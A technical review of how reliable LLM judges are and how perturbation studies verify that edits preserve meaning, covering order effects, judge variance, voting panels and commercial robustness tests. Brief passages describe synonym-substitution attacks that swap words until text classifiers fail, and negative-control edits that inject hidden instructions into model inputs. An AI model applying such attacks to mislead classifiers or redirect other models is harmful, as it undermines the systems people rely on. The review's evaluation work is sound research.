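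Scores for single items varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. Averaging over 200 items shrinks that by a factor of about 14 (√200), but a perturbation study that keeps or discards each pair relies on the individual scores. If a pair typically scores 0.82 and the threshold is 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.05 would put it below the threshold on about one run in three.

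When three judges scored the same items, the standard deviation between judges was 0.10 to 0.22, two to four times the variation between runs of the same judge. On whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score of the three for 90% of items. It required the source to state causal links explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences, and rerunning GPT-4o mini would not remove this difference.

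### Changes a judge should notice or ignore

The research organisation RAND built *Judge Reliability Harness*, the tool mentioned earlier for its reversing edits ("label flips") and paraphrases. It also changes a response's spacing or indentation, lengthens or shortens it without changing its content, and repeats identical requests.

A good judge has to react to the label flip and ignore the other changes. Testing only one of these abilities would be misleading, because a judge that always answered "same meaning" would pass every paraphrase and formatting test, and one that always answered "different" would catch every reversal.

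The RAND researchers tested four judges. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response was unsafe, and on Persuade they graded student essays from 1 to 6. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the judges.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 50% | 63% | not run |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
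| Three formatting changes | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter version | 73% | not reported | 48% |
| Unaltered response, repeated | 83% | 68% | 38% |

On FORTRESS, the judges did no better than chance on label flips. But each test had only about ten samples per judge, and a judge that gets five out of ten right could have a true accuracy from about 24% to 76%.

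The last row casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that formatting changes do more harm than paraphrases. The harness compares each verdict with the expected one, not with the judge's earlier verdict, so ordinary grading mistakes lower the score on every test. If the repeated responses were scored the same way, the judges matched the expected grade for only 38% of unaltered essays, and two of the three formatting changes scored higher than that. On HarmBench, formatting does seem to have lowered scores by 7 to 18 points, though the samples are small.

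The averages for each judge differed between benchmarks. AgentHarm, the fourth benchmark, uses records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 69% | 61% | 37% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% | 91% |

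Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini each made six mistakes on 32 AgentHarm records. Claude missed five of the 16 violations the researchers had planted and raised one false alarm, while Gemini missed two and raised four false alarms. Their accuracy is therefore the same, but the difference in their mistakes matters when deciding which perturbed responses to keep.

The length tests also need adapting for judges of meaning preservation. The longer versions contain "additional explanation", which a judge of quality may be right to ignore. But a judge of meaning should reject a longer version if the explanation adds a claim.

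### Repeatable verdicts that depend on the order

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. The judges chose the better of two answers. For 17 of the models, the researchers repeated each comparison three to five times at a temperature of zero and also swapped the order of the answers. Test-retest reliability measures how well the repeated verdicts agree after a correction for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. These are five of the judges:

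| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after swap, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 13.7% | 19.6% |

Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of all 17 judges on MT-Bench, but it also changed its verdict most often when the order of the answers was swapped. These results are compatible, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and would still choose a different answer after every swap.

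JudgeBench has objectively correct verdicts, so it gives a rough idea of how many of Qwen's errors come from order. Qwen was wrong on about 35.5% of the items. When a verdict changes after a swap, one of the two orders must have produced a wrong answer, so a change rate of 36.7% accounts for about 18 points of error. The remaining 17 points or so would be pairs that Qwen got wrong in both orders, and swapping can't reveal those. (This assumes that Qwen made about as many errors in one order as in the other.)

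One of the published measures is inconsistent with the others. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favour one position, and report 0.192 for Qwen. A bias that large would require at least 38.4% of the MT-Bench verdicts to change when the answers are swapped, twice the reported rate. The figures would roughly agree if the bias were the difference between the shares for the two positions. The order effect is large under either formula, but a researcher who adopts the paper's warning limit of 0.10 needs to know which formula it uses.

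Large order effects are avoidable, since the stronger judges didn't have them. The researchers also switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the same judges might behave differently with it turned on.

### Swapping the texts in a same-meaning test

If text A means the same as text B, then B means the same as A, so a judge asked whether they mean the same should give the same verdict when their order is swapped. This doesn't apply to a prompt that asks only whether one text entails the other, because A can entail B without B entailing A.

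In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether 1,725 pairs of sentences were "semantically equivalent", then swapped the sentences in each pair and asked again. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's F1 score against human labels fell from 0.74 to 0.72. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 both times.

These changes are small, but F1 doesn't measure how many verdicts changed. If the swap turned 100 correct "same" verdicts into "different" and 100 wrong "different" verdicts into "same", F1 would not change, even though 200 of the 1,725 verdicts (12%) had changed.

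Two other experiments did count how many verdicts changed when the two sentences were swapped. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) found that a BERT classifier changed its label for 8.5% of pairs from the same collection of sentences. BERT is a much older kind of model than today's judges. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested LLMs on contradiction, where order also shouldn't matter, and found that 49 of 495 verdicts, about 10%, depended on it. Mathematical sentences may be unusually hard, and contradiction is only one way for meaning to differ.

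*Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025), by contrast, found that order had little effect on the average result. Its models judged whether two sentences used a word such as "just" in the same sense, and swapping the sentences shifted that average by less than 0.04. Individual verdicts could again have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. None of these experiments measured how often a current judge changes its same-meaning verdict on two long responses.

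The preference results are only indirect evidence about same-meaning tests. Order effects should be weaker in a same-meaning test, because a judge choosing the better answer can favour whichever comes first, while a verdict of "same" or "different" favours neither position. Results from Guan and colleagues give this some support. When the same two models predicted which of two answers people would prefer, swapping the order of the answers lowered F1 by 0.03 and 0.05, more than in the same-meaning test. The answers in the preference test were also longer, which may explain the difference.

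Passing the swap test is weak evidence on its own that a judge can tell whether meaning was kept. A judge that calls every pair "same" always passes. So do ROUGE-L (with β = 1) and cosine similarity, even though they often score reversals of meaning above paraphrases.

### Replacing one judge with another

A researcher who starts a study with one judge may have to finish it with another, because companies update and withdraw models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges, mostly by having them choose between two answers.

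On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy was 46% for the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters), 62% for the next (4 billion) and 68% for the largest (32 billion). On PandaLM, a broader set, the smallest model scored 78% and the largest 77%. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on any of the three sets of paired answers.

Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is right on 85 of 100 pairs but they make their mistakes on different pairs, they disagree on 30. A perturbation study that changed judges halfway could therefore keep different kinds of edit before and after the change. Rescoring a sample of the old pairs with the new judge would reveal this.

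Better judges also reacted less to irrelevant changes. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts but only 12–15% of the MiniMax models'. Adding a harmless padding sentence changed 55% of the Qwen3 model's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. The newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap, so it still needs the order check.

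### What averaging and majority votes can fix

Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of original and changed responses whose meanings differ. In 80 pairs the difference is easy to see, and the judge detects it 90% of the time, independently on each run. In the other 20, the changed response weakens "must" to "should", and the judge labels the pair "same" every time.

| Decision rule | Obvious changes missed | Weakened obligations missed | Total missed |
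|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 8.0 | 20 | 28.0 |
| Majority of three runs | 2.2 | 20 | 22.2 |
| Majority of five runs | 0.7 | 20 | 20.7 |

More runs remove nearly all the random errors, but the total cannot fall below 20 because every run misses the same 20 pairs. A researcher who sent human readers only the pairs on which the runs disagreed would never find these errors.

Averaging the scores from the two orders has the same limit. Suppose the judge rates similarity out of 10, adding a point in one order and subtracting a point in the other, and the researcher accepts anything above 7. A pair with "administer" in place of "withhold" gets 7.5 and 5.5, which average 6.5, so the researcher rightly rejects it. A pair with "should" in place of "must" gets 9.5 and 7.5, which average 8.5, so the researcher wrongly accepts it.

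Even the random part may shrink less than in the table, because errors tend to recur on the same items. Yang and colleagues ran the smallest Qwen3 judge once, three times and five times on LLMBar, and the majority verdict was correct 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. They attribute the small gain to an error correlation above 0.94. But this judge is a poor example, because its accuracy on a single run was already below 50%. If its votes had been independent, voting would have lowered its accuracy, to 43% with five runs.

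Using different judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this on natural language inference, which is much closer to a same-meaning test than choosing the better answer is. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from each of three collections, and 100 people had labelled every pair. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

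effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges together are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On the first collection φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Collection | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
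|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a researcher doesn't know beforehand which judge will be best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel scored 4.5 percentage points above that average.

Shared errors are the bigger problem for a perturbation study. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed and counted the most common human label as correct. Still, agreement among these nine judges is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent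 judges would be.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided as much information as 3.51 independent ones. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. A study that counted every vote as a separate observation could therefore find a statistically significant difference that its data don't support.

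### Reliability statistics borrowed from exams

Some researchers assess judges with statistics that psychologists developed for exams. These are convenient because they need only one set of verdicts and no human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that they can reflect the texts more than the judge.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide which claims from a list of ten each short science answer contained. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. Comparing two responses claim by claim produces the same kind of data. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the correct ones. Where a statistic needs a pass mark, it is five claims.

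| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual accuracy of pass or fail | 0.928 | 1 |

KR-20 measures whether the items of a test rank people consistently. Here, an error-free scorer would have got almost the same value as a judge that was wrong on 4.7% of claims. In simulations with that error rate held fixed, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 only by making the number of claims vary more between answers.

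The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much they vary by chance. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would get the same pass or fail result on the full range of claims from which the ten were drawn. Neither measures how often the judge is right about these ten claims, and the judge's verdicts scored higher than the correct verdicts on both.

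The experiment used one judge. The answers repeated the listed claims word for word, so the judge would probably make more errors on real responses. The figures also exclude 30 of the 210 answers because the judge's output for them was unreadable. But the objection to the statistics doesn't depend on the exact error rate.

Zhu also warns that repeated runs with one prompt are not a full test of reliability, because they measure only the noise from random sampling. A researcher has to vary the wording of the instructions to find out whether a verdict depends on it. Even then, stable verdicts could all be wrong, and the researcher can detect that only by comparing them with correct labels.

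According to the labels in Zhu's experiment, the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that an answer didn't contain and rejected 0.1% of the claims it did contain. In a perturbation study, a judge like that would miss about one dropped claim in ten but would rarely report a claim as missing when it was still there. Nearly a third of its 85 errors came from five of the 130 claims on the lists, so rewriting those five might have helped more than running the judge again.

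## How perturbation studies check that meaning was kept

Researchers who perturb real text have no answer key like Zhu's, and few have people compare every pair. Most rely on a similarity threshold, quality ratings, manual review of a small sample, or another model's judgment.

### A cosine threshold for synonym swaps

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups attacked text classifiers by replacing words with supposed synonyms until the classifier gave a wrong answer. Many accepted a swap only if the cosine similarity between the old and new sentence embeddings stayed above a threshold, often 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether this threshold kept the meaning.

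They first examined 26,600 words in news texts that one attack had replaced with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. Only 20% of the replacements matched the sense in which the sentence used the original word, and 75% matched a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits but "urge" doesn't, although WordNet lists both under "recommend". The percentages are rough because a program predicted the sense of each word.

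Chiang and Lee then replaced one to ten words per text with synonyms, antonyms or random words and computed the cosines. Antonyms lowered the cosine about as much as synonyms, and even random common words mostly left it above 0.80. The scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate valid swaps from invalid ones. Comparing the vectors of single words worked better for antonyms, because the attacks used word vectors that earlier researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. But those vectors did little to reject synonyms of the wrong sense.

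Chiang and Lee advised researchers to have people check the edits, or to run controlled tests, and not to trust a sentence encoder alone.

### Equal quality as a substitute for equal meaning

Mahbub and Feng found that synonym swaps made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers, and they checked the swaps in several ways. Llama 3.3 70B chose the words, avoiding any that appeared in the question, and was told to keep the meaning. In a separate experiment on code, another model restyled working programs.

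| Check | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers read both versions | They couldn't tell which was the original | The swaps look natural |
| OpenAI's o3 stood in for human raters | Little effect on quality | Equal quality |
| Thirty hired raters, 500 pairs, five ratings per pair | No detectable difference | Equal quality on average |
| Judges that hadn't written the answers | Preferences changed much less | Lower quality isn't the main cause |
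| Test cases, for code only | Same output, after discarding 2% of programs | Same behaviour on the tested inputs |

Only the test cases compare what the two versions do. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" would pass the first check, since both sentences look natural. A quality check could miss such a change too, because the questions were about long stories and articles, and an answer that says a character acted out of fear may be as well argued as one that says the character acted out of anger.

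The average over 500 pairs can also hide a few bad swaps. Suppose 2% of the swaps ruined the answer, every rater noticed, and raters otherwise chose at random. The original would then win 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 51% of the 2,500 comparisons. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the difference from 50% would usually not be statistically significant. Swaps that improved an answer would make the damage harder to detect.

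This probably doesn't matter much for Mahbub and Feng's main claim, because they only had to show that worse answers weren't the main reason judges stopped favouring their own mistakes. Ruining 2% of the answers could raise a judge's accuracy by about two points at most, and accuracy on these cases rose by 3.2 to 6.7 points in four additional judges. Quality was the right thing to check for this purpose, but a study that needs the same claims in both versions can't use the result as evidence that they match.

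Mahbub and Feng's second experiment needed a meaning check more than their first. The judge paraphrased its competitor's correct answer so that both answers had the judge's style, and its preference for its own wrong answer went back up. They conclude that the judge was now choosing the answer it agreed with. But a judge that disagrees with an argument might also weaken it while paraphrasing, and the 500 rated pairs were all synonym swaps, so they don't test for this.

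### Twenty pairs read by hand

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, asked three LLMs to polish human-written texts. The polished texts were more alike in style, and classifiers were worse at predicting an author's age, politics or personality from them. To show that the content had survived, the researchers embedded each text before and after rewriting, and 87% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

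They give no cosines for rewrites known to have changed the meaning, and they call a separate control group inappropriate because each original serves as its own baseline. But without such a group, a reader can't tell whether 0.95 is high. In Frias's audit, which used a different encoder, instructions with a broken meaning scored as high as 0.9997.

Four of the researchers also rated 20 randomly chosen pairs of Reddit stories on a three-point scale, where 3 means only minor differences. The average was 2.97. This is good evidence that the rewrites didn't routinely change the stories, but weaker evidence about rare errors. Even if all 20 pairs were faithful, up to 14% of all the rewrites could have changed the story (at 95% confidence). The sample also included none of the essays, speeches and Facebook posts that Sourati and colleagues used to predict authors' traits.

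That gap affects how to interpret the classifiers' lower accuracy. If the LLMs changed only the style, the lost information about the authors was in their style. If the LLMs also removed some of what the authors had written about their feelings or families, part of the drop in accuracy came from missing content.

### Paraphrases rated by a judge

*PTEB* paraphrases the texts in existing tests of sentence encoders and measures how far the encoders' scores fall. It used an LLM judge to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and chose the judge by comparing three LLMs with human similarity ratings. Gemma 3 27B did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. Across the three LLMs, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 for texts of fewer than ten words to 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more.

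Gemma then rated paraphrases written by three models, including itself. The developers also measured edit distance, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

| Paraphrasing model | Similarity rating, out of 5 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.26 | 0.81 |

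Gemma had the lowest similarity rating, but they chose it because it changed the wording most and ran fastest. Edit distance keeps a paraphraser from scoring well by copying its input, but it measures only wording. For the committee sentence, the version with "rejected" reverses the meaning but has an edit distance of only 1/7 (0.14), while the full paraphrase keeps the meaning and has an edit distance of 9/10 (0.90).

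Three other judges rated Gemma's paraphrases between 4.22 and 4.68, so Gemma's high ratings weren't just bias toward its own output. Nobody checked the English paraphrases by hand. For eight other languages, two people rated 50 pairs each, and the developers accepted a language if its average was at least 3.00. On the usual version of this scale, a 3 allows important information to differ or be missing. Hausa passed with an average of 3.34, although 13% of its pairs scored 0.

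The encoders' scores on the English similarity tests fell by 3.9 points on average. *PTEB* interprets this as sensitivity to wording when the meaning stays fixed. But some of the drop could come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, because the human ratings for the original sentences would no longer apply to them. In a preliminary comparison, the scores of four of five encoders fell most with Gemma's paraphrases. Those paraphrases had the largest edit distance but also the lowest similarity rating, so the result fits either explanation.

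### Edit distance and negative controls

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM Research tool that makes 68 kinds of edit to a model's input, from typing errors to full paraphrases. It edits only inputs, so it is useful for studies that collect new responses. To measure how well each kind of edit kept the input's meaning, Tran had a Llama 3.3 70B judge compare 313 pairs of original and edited inputs, three times each.

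Tran included a negative control, a set of edits that should fail the check because they change the task or inject hidden instructions. The judge's average same-meaning rate was 0.15 for the controls and 0.67 for the edits meant to be safe. The control rules out a judge that accepts everything, since such a judge would have scored 1 on both sets.

Controls are a better test of a judge when they resemble the mistakes a study is likely to make. Suppose 100 of 1,000 edits change the meaning, and the judge accepts 67% of the 900 faithful ones. If it also accepts 15% of the changed ones, the researcher keeps 603 faithful edits and 15 changed ones, so 2.4% of the kept edits have a changed meaning. But a lost "not" or a weakened "must" is harder to catch than an injected instruction. If all 100 changes were of this kind and the judge accepted 60% of them, the share would be 9%, barely below the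 original 10%. Errors planted in otherwise faithful edits, like those described earlier for reviews and biographies, make a harder control.

The figure of 0.67 doesn't mean that a third of the safe edits changed the meaning. The judge accepted every change to formatting, punctuation conventions or padding, but its acceptance rates were low for edits that replace letters with lookalikes or insert invisible characters. Tran takes those low rates as evidence that the judge discriminates between edits, but also says that a reader recovers the same meaning from these edits, which would make the rejections false alarms.

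The 313 pairs came from only six input texts, so they are far from independent. Tran presents them as a demonstration that the check works, and the check caught two faults in the software.

Tran also paired the judge with edit distance. This is sound, because if the judge labels a pair "same" when the wording has changed a lot, it can't be accepting the pair merely because the two texts are nearly identical. Tran's argument for preferring edit distance to embedding similarity is weaker. Tran calls cosine similarity redundant and edit distance nearly independent, based on their rank correlations with the judge, which were 0.57 for cosine similarity and −0.37 for edit distance.

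But a correlation with the judge shows only how often two scores agree. If the judge and the cosine both rate the same reversals as keeping the meaning, their agreement is a shared error. A correlation of 0.57 also leaves plenty of disagreement, and only a person or a known answer can show which score is right. Edit distance measures changes in wording whatever its correlation with the judge, so Tran didn't need the correlation to justify using it. Edit distance is least useful for minimal edits, where it is small whether or not the meaning is kept.

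### A rewrite that the judge passed

In one of Tran's published examples, the judge labeled a pair "same" but seems to have missed a change in meaning. An LLM was supposed to reframe the original input, "What is the capital of France", while keeping the task and its answer. The rewrite begins "Why did the capital of France", and the rest is not shown because the paper cuts its examples to 29 characters.

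A question that begins "Why did the capital of France" is hard to complete in a way that asks for the name of a city. For example, "Why did the capital of France become Paris?" includes the name and asks for a reason. A model could correctly answer "Paris" to the original question and describe medieval kings in answer to the rewrite, but a consistency test would count the difference against it.

For each family of edits, Tran shows the pair with the median edit distance among those the judge had passed, so this example wasn't picked for being a failure. One example can't give an error rate, but reading a few dozen accepted pairs would show whether this one is a fluke.

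The pairs in which the model's answer changed are especially worth reading, because bad edits are concentrated there. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accepted edits changed the question's meaning, and 16 of those changed the model's answer. If 4% of the 980 faithful edits, or about 39, also changed the answer, then bad edits make up 2% of all edits but 29% of the changed answers (16 of 55). This problem was extreme in the synonym attacks because they searched for any swap that would make the classifier fail.

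Tran gives twelve examples of changed answers, and the edits behind them look harmless. When "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" became "Which off the following", a model switched from wind, the right answer, to snow. Across 1,172 questions, edits of this kind barely affected any model's average accuracy, but they changed about fifty answers for each model.

### Two answers to the same prompt

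In Tran's multiple-choice test, the software checks which option the model ranks highest. This involves no random sampling, so a changed answer results from the edit. With free-text responses, a model that samples its words can give two different answers to the same prompt. If a researcher rewords the prompt, collects one new response and finds a difference, the rewording may not have caused it.

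*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) provides the missing baseline with a four-step method called distribution-based perturbation analysis.

1. Collect several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the altered one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original answers, then of every original answer with every answer to the altered prompt.
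3. Measure how far the two sets of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two prompts many times and count how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large. That share is the p-value.

Suppose a researcher collects three answers per prompt from two models. The average cosines are:

| | Original answers with each other | Original answers with new answers | Difference |
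|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Comparing one old answer with one new answer would give a score of about 0.80 for both models. The baseline shows that Model A's answers vary this much even without the rewording, while Model B's vary more after it.

To test whether Model B's difference could be due to chance, the researcher pools its six answers and relabels three of them as "original", which can be done in 20 ways. For simplicity, suppose every pair of answers to the same prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.90 and every pair from different prompts has 0.80.

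| Answers relabelled "original" | Ways | Within the group | Between groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three from the same prompt | 2 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Two from one prompt, one from the other | 18 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.011 |

Two of the 20 relabellings give a difference of at least 0.10, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Three answers per prompt are therefore too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even though the two groups separate perfectly. With four answers each, the same pattern gives 2/70 = 0.03, and with five it gives 2/252 = 0.008.

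The researcher has to shuffle the answers, not the cosines, because each answer contributes to several cosines, so the cosines aren't independent. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the difference between averages, which lets them compare the full distributions of the two sets.

### What the baseline can't repair

Rauba and colleagues say that a significant result implies a detectable shift in meaning. That is too strong when the similarity score is a cosine, because a cosine also responds to wording and style. In one experiment they put a role such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" in front of a medical question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles to alter them. The number of roles with a significant effect depended on the score:

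| Similarity score | Medical roles, out of 4 | Other roles, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, OpenAI's ada-002 | 0 | 3 |
| Cosine, each of three other encoders | 4 | 4 |
| BLEU | 1 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 | 1 |

Only ada-002 came close to the expected pattern. The other encoders detected an effect of every role, though the effects of the medical roles were small. ROUGE-L flagged the fewest roles, even though Rauba and colleagues warn that BLEU and ROUGE are too sensitive to small changes. A comedian might give the same medical advice as a doctor in a different tone, so even the expected pattern doesn't show that the advice changed.

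Testing eight roles also makes a chance finding more likely. The paper recommends dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/8 ≈ 0.006. Two of ada-002's three findings had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so they would no longer be significant.

A result that isn't significant is just as hard to interpret. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues made some edits to patient descriptions that should not have changed the models' recommendations, such as a new name, and others that should have, such as a different cholesterol level. According to their conference poster, the highest detection rate for any model was 23% at a false alarm rate of 5%. They treat this as a measure of the models, but a model may have changed its recommendation, say from "no statin" to "statin", while the cosine hardly changed.

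An LLM judge could replace the cosine, since the method accepts any similarity score. With ten answers per prompt, the judge would have to compare all 190 pairs among the 20 answers. The researcher would then learn whether, by the judge's ratings, answers to different prompts agree less often than answers to the same prompt.

### Robustness tests in commercial software

Some companies sell tests that compare responses before and after a perturbation. In LatticeFlow's *Text Robustness*, a model answers a question, then answers versions of it that have typing errors or are reworded, and a judge compares each new response with the first. The criteria for equivalence are close to a definition of meaning preservation: the same core facts, numbers and yes-or-no decisions, no contradictions, and no added or missing information that would materially change the answer. The score is the share of responses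 judged equivalent.

LatticeFlow's documentation describes only one response to the unaltered question. If a model's answers to the same question agree only 85% of the time, it will score about 0.85 even if typing errors don't affect it, which is below the 0.9 that LatticeFlow labels "highly robust". In one of LatticeFlow's examples of fragility, a model gives the boiling point of water as 100 degrees Celsius, then as 212 after a paraphrase. The paraphrase may have caused the error, but the model might also sometimes give the wrong figure for the original question. The judge model also writes the paraphrases, and the documentation mentions no check that they ask the same thing as the original.

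IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) samples only five records by default and doesn't specify what counts as a changed response. Its formula divides the number of perturbations that changed the response by the total, so a perfectly stable model would score 0. But according to the same page, a score near 1 means the model is robust. If 2 of 20 perturbations changed the response, the formula gives 0.10, and a user following that guidance would conclude that the model is very sensitive.

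Amazon's test measures wording. According to AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*, "semantic robustness" for general text generation uses the word error rate, which is the number of word edits divided by the length of the original. Lower is better. If a model's answer were "The committee approved the budget on Monday", changing "approved" to "rejected" would give a rate of 1/7, or 0.14, while the faithful paraphrase about the panel and the spending plan would give 9/7, or 1.29.
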